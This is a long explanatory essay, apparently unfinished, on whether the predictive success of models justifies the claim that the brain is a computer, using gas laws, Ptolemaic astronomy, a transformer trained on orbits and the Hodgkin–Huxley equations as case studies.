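# Is the Computer Model of the Brain Justified by Its Predictive Success?

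## Maps, models and the claim that the brain is a computer

The claim that the brain is a computer holds that perceiving, remembering and deciding are kinds of computation carried out by nerve cells. The idea took its modern form in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified on-off neurons can perform logical operations. It now guides most of cognitive science and much of neuroscience. Researchers in these fields write equations and programs that predict what people will do or how nerve cells will fire, and some of the predictions are very accurate. But all these models leave out most of what biologists know about brains, and many include assumptions their builders know to be false, so it is not obvious what the accurate predictions justify. Philosophers of science disagree about this problem in general. Realists take a theory's success as a reason to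 believe what it implies about things nobody has observed, while instrumentalists take it only as a reason to keep using the theory.

The problem is harder to see with the brain because people treat three claims as one. The first is that a particular model, meaning a single set of equations or program, predicts some stated phenomenon well. The second is that the computational framework, the general approach of describing the brain as computing, is useful because it leads researchers to good models and experiments. The third and strongest is that the brain literally is a computer, so it computes whether or not any scientist describes it that way.

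Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for the others. The US National Hurricane Center can predict storm surges with computer simulations, but nobody concludes that the sea is running a program. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff makes the same distinction for the brain when introducing his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025). He says that talk of computation might help modellers, but that brains do not literally compute. Anyone who defends the literal claim has to explain what relation between a physical system and a computation makes the system perform it. Philosophers call this relation implementation, and a model's predictive accuracy is not enough to establish it.

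### The map and the territory

The usual warning in this dispute, "A map is not the territory," comes from *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics*, a paper that the Polish engineer Alfred Korzybski read to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931. His example was three cities, with Dresden lying between Paris and Warsaw. A map that shows the order as Dresden, Paris, Warsaw will mislead a traveller, but a map with the right order lets the traveller work out where Dresden is, even though it has almost nothing else in common with the cities.

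In a 1933 book, Korzybski spelled out a second point of the example, that a correct map "has a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness." Mapping as Process, in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (2026), traces how this point was lost. S. I. Hayakawa's popular 1939 restatement dropped the premise about similar structure, and later writers quoted his version as Korzybski's. The short slogan is true of every model, so it cannot be used to distinguish good models from bad ones. The full remark raises a question that evidence can answer, namely which relations in the territory a given map preserves.

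Harry Beck's 1931 design for the London Underground map preserves the order of the stations and the connections between lines, but not the distances. This does not matter to a passenger who only wants to change trains. But a walker who concludes from the map that two stations must be far apart has mistaken a feature of the map for a feature of London. Someone who attributed to nerve cells symbols, steps or error signals that exist only in a scientist's equations would be making the same mistake about the brain. Showing that a scientist has done this requires evidence about the brain's structure, and repeating that "the map is not the territory" is not enough.

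The statistician George Box gave a version of this warning when he said that all models are wrong, though some are useful. In their 1987 textbook, quoted by Today in Science History, Box and Norman Draper put the practical question as "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful." Another statistician, David Cox, found the saying unhelpful because simplification is the whole point of a model. He had a point, since the word "wrong" doesn't distinguish a map that leaves out street names from one that puts the cities in the wrong order.

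Some people object to the map-territory metaphor itself. *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the metaphor relies on an unexamined correspondence theory of truth, on which a statement is true when it matches reality, because anyone who compares a map with a territory has already assumed that there is a territory and that maps can refer to it. The essay proposes instead that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts what we experience. On that view, there seems to be no difference between a model that predicts well and a model that is true.

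The gap does not close entirely. Two models can agree on every observation so far and disagree about observations nobody has made yet, and a defender of predicted experience has to count those as well. The remaining gap is between tested and untested predictions, and most of the questions about brain models can still be asked in those terms. A commenter on the essay replied more modestly that a programmer hunting a bug looks for the difference between how the software works and how the programmer believes it works, and needs no theory of truth to do it. The essay itself keeps the metaphor for this sort of use, as a label for cases where people confuse their thoughts with reality.

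### Abstraction and idealisation

A modeller can simplify by abstraction, which leaves details out, or by idealisation, which adds something the modeller knows to be false. According to one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, an abstraction is true as far as it goes, because leaving a feature out does not misdescribe it. Assuming that the ice on a rink has no friction is an idealisation, because real ice has a little. Most models combine the two. An equation for a nerve cell that omits the blood supply is an abstraction, and if it also treats the branching cell as a single point, it is an idealisation too. The distinction can be unclear, since some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, also call it abstraction when a modeller neglects a factor that affects the outcome.

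Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), sorted idealisations by the reasons scientists have for making them:

- Galilean idealisation makes a problem easy enough to solve. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance, had no vacuum, and studied the least resistant setting available as if it were one. The scientist expects to remove the falsehood when mathematics or computers improve.
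- Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. Here the falsehood can stay for good, because its job is to mark what does not matter.
- Multiple-models idealisation builds several models that contradict one another, since no single model can be as precise, as general and as accurate as scientists would like. The US National Weather Service forecasts from three incompatible models because it has found that this gives the best predictions.

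Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, argue that the list needs a fourth entry. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, a model of animals that compete for a resource. Hawks fight until they are injured or the opponent retreats, and Doves retreat as soon as the opponent escalates. When the harm from injury outweighs the benefit of the resource, Hawks do well when most of the population are Doves, but Doves do better than Hawks when most are Hawks, so the population settles into a mixture of the two. The animals in the model reproduce asexually, meet at random and form an infinite population. No real species is like this. But John Maynard Smith and George Price, who built the model, wanted to show only that selection among individuals could produce restraint in fighting, which biologists had commonly explained by selection among groups. A model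 of a brain can likewise show that a network of simple cells could store a memory, without showing how any actual brain stores one.

These reasons have consequences that scientists can check. Removing a false assumption that is there only for convenience should leave the predictions as good or make them better, while removing one that marks something irrelevant should change almost nothing. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes several philosophers as relying on the second check, which means replacing the idealisation with the truth and seeing whether the predictions change.

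### One mole of carbon dioxide

A gas is simple enough to run the check by hand. For one mole of gas, the ideal gas law is

P = RT / V

where P is the pressure, V the volume and T the absolute temperature. R is a constant, 0.0821 with pressure in atmospheres and volume in litres. Physicists derive the law by supposing that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Both suppositions are false of every real gas. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected for both:

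P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

The constant b is the volume that the molecules' own bulk makes unavailable, so that less room remains for them to move in and the pressure rises. The term a/V² stands for their mutual attraction, which holds them back from the walls and lowers the pressure. For carbon dioxide b is about 0.0427 litres per mole, and a is about 3.59 in matching units. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the equations give these pressures in atmospheres:

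| Volume | Ideal law | Corrected for size only | Van der Waals (both corrections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 litres | 2.46 | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| 1 litre | 24.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| 0.1 litre | 246 | 430 | 71 |

Judged against the van der Waals equation, the ideal law is off by about one per cent in 10 litres. In 1 litre it is about 11 per cent too high, which is good enough for many uses, but in 0.1 litre it is off by a factor of three and a half. The false suppositions are the same in every row, but they matter more in a smaller vessel. Between 1 litre and 0.1 litre, b rises from 4 to 43 per cent of the vessel's volume, and the attraction term grows a hundredfold. Anyone who calls an idealisation harmless therefore needs to state the range in which that is true.

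The middle column shows that testing false assumptions one at a time can mislead. A physicist who corrected only the size of the molecules would replace a false assumption with a more accurate one but get a worse prediction, at 1 litre and far more so at 0.1 litre, because the two errors of the ideal law partly cancel. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, doubts that, in general, one can divide a model into accurate parts that produce its success and inaccurate parts that do no harm. The gas example does not fully support that doubt, since each correction has its own term and a physicist can study it alone.

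The bottom row is for a mole of carbon dioxide squeezed into 0.1 litre at 300 kelvin. Under these conditions, part of the gas condenses to liquid, and the pressure settles at roughly 66 atmospheres. The van der Waals figure of 71 is fairly close, even though the calculation wrongly treats the contents as one uniform fluid.

So van der Waals's equation is still an idealised model, though less so, and it has faults of its own. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have set the standard too high by requiring de-idealisation to reverse every distortion fully, and that scientists can justify an idealisation by comparing it with something only somewhat more realistic. This lower standard helps neuroscience, where nobody has the complete theory that a full reversal would need.

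### Adequacy for purpose

If every model is false somewhere, evaluators need a better standard than complete truth. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker lists several difficulties in evaluating models: few observations of the target, opaque workings, parts that make sense only together, and doubt about how to measure quality at all. Parker proposes judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose. In one version of the idea, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given context if people who use it there are very likely to achieve that purpose. The context includes the users, their method and their circumstances as well as the target. A storm-surge model may be adequate for trained forecasters predicting whether the water will pass a danger level in the next 48 hours, but useless for other purposes.

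The gas example shows that such verdicts can depend on the purpose even when the equation, the gas and the vessel are the same. An engineer who used the ideal law to decide how strong to make the 0.1-litre vessel would build it for 246 atmospheres, so it would be heavy but safe. A technician who used the same law to calculate how much carbon dioxide the vessel holds from a gauge reading of 66 atmospheres would get about a quarter of a mole, when the correct amount is one mole.

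Climate science already works this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes researchers who gave some climate models less weight, or none, in estimates of future warming but not in estimates of some other variables. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that this approach can fail as a tool of evaluation when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. Brain research has the same division of labour, since many modellers depend on recordings made by other laboratories. The purpose can also be to predict an outcome for roughly the right reasons, in which case a model that is accurate only because its errors cancel is inadequate.

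More detail is not always an improvement either. Bonini's paradox, named after the Stanford business professor Charles Bonini, is that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. If engineers simulated all of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain, the simulation would be as puzzling as the brain, although they could stop, alter and rerun it. The paradox is a good reason to use simple models, but not a reason to think they are true.

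### Levels of description, and black boxes

Models of the brain also differ in what they describe. In *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr set out three levels of description. At the computational level, a scientist describes what a system does, as a relation between inputs and outputs, and why it does it. At the algorithmic level, the scientist describes how the system represents the inputs and what steps turn them into outputs. At the implementational level, the scientist describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

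Two shop tills can add 17 and 25 in different ways. One adds the columns and carries the one, while the other starts at 17 and counts up 25 times. Both show 42, so they match at Marr's computational level but use different algorithms, and either algorithm could run on gears or transistors. An observer can't tell the tills apart from their totals alone, but might by timing them, because counting takes longer for larger numbers. Similarly, a model that predicts people's answers perfectly can be wrong about every step that leads to them. Marr's name for his top level, "computational", can also mislead, because a physicist can state the function that relates a falling stone's height to the time it takes to land without the stone having to calculate anything.

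A model can predict accurately even if nobody can state its steps. In a transparent model, people can state the parts and steps and interpret each one. The van der Waals equation is transparent because b relates to the size of the molecules and a to the attraction between them, and critics can challenge either one. Engineers could train an artificial neural network on thousands of pressure readings until it predicted the pressure of carbon dioxide just as well, but its many internal numbers might mean nothing to anybody. That would be a black-box model, which people judge by its inputs and outputs because its workings are hidden or too complex to interpret. The network might happen to contain something that corresponds to attraction between molecules, but its users couldn't tell without much more work.

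A model can be easy to understand without explaining the mechanism behind what it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls models phenomenological if they represent only observable properties and posit no hidden mechanism. One example is Robert Boyle's discovery that a gas's pressure times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. The rule is easy to follow, but it contains nothing about molecules.

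### Kinds of agreement with data

"The model agrees with the data" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in strength.

Fit to known data is the weakest evidence for a model. A physicist who adjusts the constants a and b until the van der Waals curve passes through two measured pressures learns very little, because an equation with two adjustable constants will pass through almost any two points. *Empirical Math Model* (US Office of Nuclear Energy, 2013) uses the history of the gas law to distinguish this kind of curve fitting from real prediction.

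Held-out prediction is a stricter test. The modeller sets some measurements aside, fits the model to the rest, and predicts the ones set aside. The test detects formulas that merely fit the chance features of one data set. But held-out data usually come from the same apparatus and range as the data used for fitting. The ideal gas law would pass such a test, to within a few per cent, on volumes between 5 and 10 litres, and the result would not show that the law is inaccurate at 0.1 litre.

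Predicting a new kind of observation is a still stronger form of success. With the constants given above, the van der Waals equation implies that carbon dioxide cannot condense at any pressure above about 304 kelvin, which matches the measured temperature. But the values of a and b in textbook tables are usually calculated from that temperature and the pressure that goes with it, so the agreement is only fit. The volume of a mole at the same critical point is not used in the calculation, so the equation does predict it. The predicted volume is 0.128 litres, more than a third higher than the measured value of about 0.094. How impressive an agreement is depends on what the modeller already knew when choosing the numbers, and readers of a scientific paper often have to search for that information.

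In prediction under intervention, experimenters change part of the system and check whether the model predicts the effect. This is the strongest of the four because it can distinguish between models that have different mechanisms but make the same predictions for the data at hand, a situation known as mimicry. If a mechanic disables the part that carries the one, a shop till that adds columns will give 32 for 17 plus 25, while a till that counts has no such part and will still give 42. In brains, experimenters can silence a group of cells, or block one kind of channel in a cell's membrane, and compare the result with each model's prediction.

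The order is a rule of thumb. A prediction that holds for thousands of new people may be worth more than an intervention that also damages neighbouring tissue. How strong the evidence must be also depends on the claim. Successful prediction of held-out data in the intended range is usually enough to justify using a model there, but believing that the model describes a real mechanism requires intervention or another way to rule out rival explanations. Even a perfect record on all four would not show by itself that the target computes. A storm-surge model could have such a record, including correct predictions of what happens when engineers raise a sea wall, and few people would take that as evidence about whether the sea is a computer.

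## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction from a false or missing mechanism

For about fourteen centuries, astronomers predicted where the planets would appear by assuming that the Earth stands still and everything else moves around it. Claudius Ptolemy gave this system its lasting form in Alexandria in the second century AD. Because the system worked despite being false, philosophers often use it to test claims about what a theory's success proves. A similar case appeared in 2025, when a neural network predicted simulated orbits very accurately, but apparently without using the law of gravity that had generated them.

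Planets sometimes stop and move backwards against the stars for some weeks. Ptolemy explained this by having each planet move round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle, the deferent. When the planet is on the side of the epicycle nearest the Earth, its backward motion on the epicycle outpaces the centre's forward motion, so the planet appears to reverse. Planets also speed up and slow down during each circuit. To account for this, Ptolemy put the Earth slightly to one side of the deferent's centre and chose another point, the equant, at the same distance on the other side. The epicycle's centre moves along the deferent at a varying speed, but an observer at the equant would see it move at a constant angular rate.

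### Two systems, the same directions

Suppose for simplicity that the orbits are circles in one plane and that each planet keeps a constant speed. Let M be the position of Mars measured from the Sun, and E the position of the Earth measured from the Sun. An observer on Earth sees Mars in the direction of

M − E = M + (−E)

Taking the radius of the Earth's orbit as 1, M goes round a circle of radius 1.52 every 1.88 years, and the reversed arrow −E goes round a circle of radius 1 every year. Their sum traces a small circle whose centre moves round a large one, which is a deferent with one epicycle. Ptolemy's system would therefore have worked perfectly if the true orbits had been circles, as Rushkin (2015) points out in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*.

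Ptolemy could measure only angles, so he could find the ratio of the two circles' radii but not their actual sizes. For Mars he gave the deferent a radius of 60 units and the epicycle 39.5, a ratio of 0.658. The radii of the Earth's and Mars's orbits, 1 and 1.52, have the same ratio. The table follows Mars from the day it is opposite the Sun in the sky. The pairs of numbers are distances along two fixed axes, with the Earth at zero.

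| Days | Sun-centred: M − E, in Earth–Sun distances | Ptolemy: deferent plus epicycle, in his units | Direction in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.52, 0) | (20.5, 0) | 0° |
| 18 | (0.55, −0.06) | (21.6, −2.2) | −5.9° |
| 91 | (1.02, 0.13) | (40.3, 5.0) | +7.1° |

Ptolemy's coordinates for Mars are all about 39.5 times the sun-centred ones. Multiplying both coordinates by the same number does not change the direction, so both systems have Mars moving backwards at 18 days and well ahead of its starting point at 91 days. For Venus and Mercury the circles swap roles, with the deferent as the Earth's reversed orbit and the epicycle as the planet's own orbit.

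With circular orbits, the two systems must predict the same directions as a matter of geometry, so no record of directions, however long or precise, could show which is correct. Psychologists face a milder form of this mimicry when two mechanisms of memory search predict the same response times. Scholz (2022), in *From heliocentrism to epicycles*, suspects that Greek astronomers arrived at epicycles by working out how a sun-centred system would look from the Earth. Aristarchus proposed such a system in the third century BC, and the first documented work on epicycles came at most a generation later. Scholz admits that the evidence for a connection is circumstantial.

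In Ptolemy's system, the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all turn once a year, in step with the Sun. An Earth-centred system has to treat these matches as three separate coincidences. In the sun-centred system that Nicolaus Copernicus published in 1543, all three result from the Earth's own orbit. A sun-centred system also fixes the relative sizes of the orbits, which *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* notes were missing from Ptolemy's work. Both are good reasons to prefer Copernicus's system, but neither changes where the planets are predicted to appear.

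### Distances, phases and stars

Planetary orbits are slightly elongated, and the equant compensates for this surprisingly well. *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* (2020) calculates that an off-centre circle with constant speed misplaces Mars by up to 15 degrees, while adding an equant keeps the error within 30 arcminutes, about the width of the full Moon. Astronomers' predictions were less accurate in practice, and Copernicus once noted that Mars was more than two degrees ahead of its position in the tables.

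Historians who examined the books and tables of the period have found no trace of medieval astronomers adding epicycles to epicycles to correct such errors, though The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* repeats this popular story. This matters because astronomers could have fitted any smooth path with enough circles, whereas Ptolemy's actual system was rigid enough that its predictions could fail.

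Around 1600 Johannes Kepler used the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe to model the orbit of Mars as a circle around the Sun with an equant. He fitted the model to four sightings of Mars opposite the Sun, and it matched all twelve he had to within 2 arcminutes. The eight he had not used for fitting served as what would now be called held-out data. But the model placed the centre of the orbit 11.3 per cent of a radius from the Sun, while the height of Mars above and below the plane of the Earth's orbit, which depends on distance, implied a figure between 8.0 and 9.9 per cent. When Kepler moved the centre to fit the heights, the errors in direction rose to 8 arcminutes in places. He thought Tycho's data too accurate to account for errors that large, and eventually replaced the circle with an ellipse.

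Rushkin shows algebraically why the false model predicted directions so well. An equant best matches the changing angular speed on a slightly elongated ellipse when the distances from the Sun to the centre and from the centre to the equant are in the ratio 5 to 3. Kepler's fitted ratio was 4.7 to 3. The settings that give the best directions put the centre of the orbit in the wrong place, so Kepler could discover the fault only by checking something other than directions.

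Ptolemy's own model of the Moon had a similar fault. He varied the Moon's distance by almost a factor of two to get its directions right. This implied that the Moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times, which anyone could see was false.

Ptolemy placed Venus nearer to the Earth than the Sun is, with the centre of its epicycle always on the line from the Earth to the Sun. If that were right, the sunlit side of Venus would always face mostly away from us, and we would see only crescents. In 1610 Galileo watched Venus through a telescope as it changed from nearly round to a crescent, so it must pass behind the Sun as well as in front. This refuted Ptolemy's arrangement, but not his calculations of the planet's direction in the sky.

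It did not refute Tycho, who had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Tycho's system has the same M − E and the same distances as Copernicus's and differs only in which body stays still, so no observation of the planets' relative positions can distinguish the two. In 1687 Isaac Newton's mechanics gave a reason to prefer Copernicus's, since a body as heavy as the Sun could not circle one as light as the Earth. Direct evidence that the Earth moves came from the stars. In 1729 James Bradley reported that they shift by about 20 arcseconds over the year because the Earth's motion changes the apparent direction of their light. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the much smaller shift of a nearby star when viewed from opposite sides of the Earth's orbit. A follower of Tycho could still have given every star its own yearly loop, but would have had no reason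 to do so except to save the system.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's mechanics. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next item in a sequence. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded each system as a sequence of positions at intervals of a week or six months. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and received the positions and the length of the interval, but no masses or forces.

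On solar systems outside its training data, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation. A planet moves little in a week, which makes a high score easier to get, but the model's mean squared error one step ahead was still about six thousand times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the planet's last position.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalised from a few examples, reasoning that a learner with the right theory would extrapolate from new data as the theory suggests. They made 100 small data sets whose answers depended only on the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics (masses, relative positions and relative velocities) and retrained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

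A more direct test used gravitational force. The researchers retrained the network on the true force at 1 per cent of the points in the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to what it predicted. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of planet and star and r is the distance between them. Five samples of the predictions gave five other formulas:

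| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple comparison method, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search did not cause the errors.

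The comparison was not entirely fair, because the planets' positions did not reveal their masses. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path round a much heavier star, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. But this explains only part of the failure. The training data included two true force values from every test orbit, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses, leaving only the distance to vary. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths do reveal their masses, and got a force proportional to m₁/e^r.

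The table is weaker evidence for their further conclusion that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. All five formulas come from the predictions of one retrained network, and a search for a compact formula will return something arbitrary when no compact formula fits. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on a few orbits, without telling them that the numbers to predict were forces. Most of the results were poor, but the test was small and the models are now old.

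In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those for distant bins. After training, the codes still represented space only roughly, and a network cannot work out a force that depends on distance without a good representation of space. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs to stop small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions each network could use.

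When a network was given 100 past positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The networks with the longer record also made better forecasts. So a network can predict orbits by continuing an ellipse, as Kepler did, without calculating forces. Liu concludes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that many world models can do equally well when the only task is to predict planets.

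The force result is less surprising than it looks. For a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so a network that receives two positions and accurately predicts a third must produce something equivalent to the acceleration. Nor does the presence of a quantity inside a network show that the network uses it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from its activity almost perfectly. When they overwrote that energy signal with one from another state, the prediction hardly changed. Liu and colleagues relied on reading quantities out and did not run an intervention like this, so it remains open whether their networks predict by means of ellipses and forces or merely contain them.

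Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) put more physics into the training in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. When a network also learned each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, the average squared error of its long forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–Sun distances). A network that compared bodies in pairs had the lowest forecasting error, 0.06, but a different one, which had learned to predict how its own internal state changes as a planet moves, did best on the direction of the force. Its average score was 0.54, against 0.34 for the plain network and 1 for perfect agreement. The force scores come from a single training run, so the ranking could change. According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), the law can be recovered from a network designed to represent bodies and the forces between pairs of them, though the engineers have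 then supplied much of the answer.

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, use both Ptolemy and the orbital network to warn brain scientists against mistaking prediction for explanation. The warning applies to networks that predict brain activity. But Vafa and colleagues could tell that the orbital network had missed the law because they had written the law into the simulation, and nobody has a comparable description of the brain's mechanism to check a network against.

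### What success gives reason to believe

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave realism its best-known defence, the no-miracles argument. He argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Ptolemy's system succeeded because it got the difference between Earth's orbit and each planet's orbit nearly right, and the direction in which we see a planet depends only on that difference. Its success was therefore no miracle, but its claim that the Earth is motionless contributed nothing to it. A realist can accept this by crediting only the parts of a theory that produce its success. But Ptolemy's contemporaries could not identify those parts this way, because they did not know that the system was reproducing the difference between two orbits.

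In 1981, Larry Laudan attacked the inference from success to truth with a list of successful but false theories, including the crystalline spheres that ancient and medieval astronomers thought carried the planets, the phlogiston theory of burning and the caloric theory of heat. Realists often answer that only novel predictions should count, meaning predictions of facts that nobody used in building the theory. This answer works well for Ptolemy's system, which predicted more of the kind of data it was built on but failed on the Moon's apparent size and the phases of Venus.

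Newton's theory is a harder case for the realist. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of the place that Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, which was a clearly novel prediction. Le Verrier later attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, but that planet does not exist. Albert Einstein's general relativity explained the irregularity in 1915, and it does not treat gravity as a force. Newton's law, which Vafa and colleagues hoped to find in their network, is therefore an excellent approximation but probably not a true description of why planets move as they do.

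In 1989 John Worrall proposed structural realism as a compromise, holding that a theory's success supports its mathematical relations but not its account of the things they relate. His main example was Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light, which physicists kept after they gave up the ether Fresnel thought light travelled in. The orbits fit this view well. M − E survived the move from Ptolemy to Copernicus, and Newton's inverse-square relation survives in Einstein's theory as the limit for weak gravity and slow motion. But the lasting relations are much easier to identify afterwards. A structural realist in 1600 might have trusted the yearly epicycles because they matched the Sun suspiciously well, but could have found equally good reasons to trust the equant, which Kepler then replaced. The view also offers little help with a network whose internal relations nobody can state.

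Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), replies to Putnam that current theories succeed because scientists have discarded the ones that failed. He argues that scientists who accept a theory commit themselves to working with it, but need believe only that it is empirically adequate, which means that everything it says about observable things is true. A theory such as Ptolemy's that puts Venus in the wrong place is not empirically adequate, even if it always gives the planet's direction from Earth correctly, because a traveller could go and look at Venus. Gravitational force is not observable, so van Fraassen would let an astronomer use Newton's law without believing in the force. His distinction is awkward for brain research, because he counts as observable only what unaided senses can detect, and nobody can observe the firing of a single nerve cell without instruments.

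The economist Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay. He argued that a theory should be judged only by whether it predicts the phenomena it is meant to cover well enough, however unrealistic its assumptions. For example, a theory that assumes an expert billiard player calculates the geometry and physics of each shot can predict the shots even though the player does no such calculations. By this standard, an astronomer who wants to know where to point a telescope may calculate as if Mars rode on an epicycle. Modellers of the brain can defend much of their work in the same way.

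Friedman's defence is weakest when someone wants to use a theory for something new. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 1992 with the example of a used car. A buyer who cared only about how the car will perform would still look under the bonnet, because a test drive covers few of the conditions the car will meet. In the same way, a theory's assumptions are evidence about how it will perform in cases nobody has tried. The Transmitter remarks that the orbital network could never send a rocket to the Moon. This is because the network learned only from bodies that coast. Newton's equation lets an engineer add an engine's thrust to the pull of gravity, while Ptolemy's circles have no place for thrust.

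## The Hodgkin–Huxley equations: a transparent model with acknowledged gaps

Nerve cells signal over distances with nerve impulses (also called action potentials or spikes), which are pulses of voltage that last about a millisecond and travel along the cell's fibre. In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, the British physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) gave equations that predict the shape and speed of an impulse from measurements on fibres they had prevented from producing one. Each term in the equations has a stated meaning, unlike the 109 million numbers in the orbital network. Hodgkin and Huxley also said which parts of their account they could not vouch for. Biologists have since found the molecules responsible for the impulse, so we can compare what the equations' success justified believing in 1952 with what turned out to be true.

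### From a clamped membrane to an equation

The inside of a resting nerve fibre is about 65 millivolts negative relative to the outside. There is more sodium outside the fibre and more potassium inside, and both carry a positive charge. If the membrane lets sodium through, sodium flows in and raises the voltage. If it lets potassium through, potassium flows out and lowers the voltage. Each flow would stop at a particular voltage, the ion's equilibrium potential. In squid fibres, this was about 115 millivolts above the resting voltage for sodium and 12 below it for potassium. Huxley (2002), in *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, recalls that he and Hodgkin found in 1939 that the inside of the fibre becomes positive during an impulse. A membrane that became leaky to every ion would bring the voltage only close to zero, so this overshoot needed another explanation.

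The difficulty was a feedback loop in which voltage changes how easily ions cross the membrane, the ions carry current, and the current changes the voltage. The voltage clamp, which Kenneth Cole and George Marmont had pioneered in the United States, breaks this loop. The experimenter threads a wire into the fibre and sets a voltage, and an electronic circuit supplies the current needed to hold it there. Since the voltage stays constant, the current from the circuit matches the ionic current. Hodgkin and Huxley used the giant axon of the squid, a fibre about half a millimetre thick. They separated the sodium current from the potassium current by replacing the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, which hardly crosses the membrane.

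In modern notation, their equation for the current I through a small area of membrane is

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) + g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) + g_L (V − E_L)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, where C is its capacity to store charge and V is the voltage. The other three terms are the currents of potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. Each is a conductance, which measures how easily the ions cross, multiplied by the distance of the voltage from that ion's equilibrium potential E. The constants g_K and g_Na are the largest possible conductances, and n, m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each is in use. All three obey an equation of the same form:

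dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

The rates α and β depend only on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley offered a physical picture in which n is the proportion of charged particles in a position that lets potassium through, α is the rate at which particles move into that position, and β is the rate at which they leave it. If potassium can cross only where four independent particles are all in position, the proportion of open sites is n⁴. Sodium can cross only where three particles of another kind are in position, which gives m³, and a blocking particle is absent, which gives h.

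The table, calculated from their formulas, shows what happens at 6.3°C when an experimenter suddenly raises the voltage 50 millivolts above rest and holds it there. The time constant is the time each variable takes to complete about 63 per cent of its change.

| Variable | Role | Value at rest | Value it approaches | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | opens the path for sodium | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.3 ms |
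| h | keeps the sodium path unblocked | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.1 ms |
| n | opens the path for potassium | 0.32 | 0.86 | 2.1 ms |

Because m changes fastest, sodium gets through first. The sodium conductance peaks at about 21 millisiemens per square centimetre after 0.8 milliseconds, when the potassium conductance is only 2. After 5 milliseconds, the sodium conductance has fallen to about 1 and the potassium conductance has risen to 15.

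An impulse follows the same sequence, except that the voltage is free to change. A shock of 15 millivolts raises m, so sodium enters and pushes the voltage up, which raises m further. Within a few milliseconds the voltage is about 100 millivolts above rest. By then h is falling, which shuts off the sodium, and n is rising, so potassium flows out and brings the voltage down. The potassium path is slow to close, so the voltage dips below its resting level for several milliseconds. A second shock has little or no effect until h and n recover, an interval called the refractory period.

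### What they fitted and what they predicted

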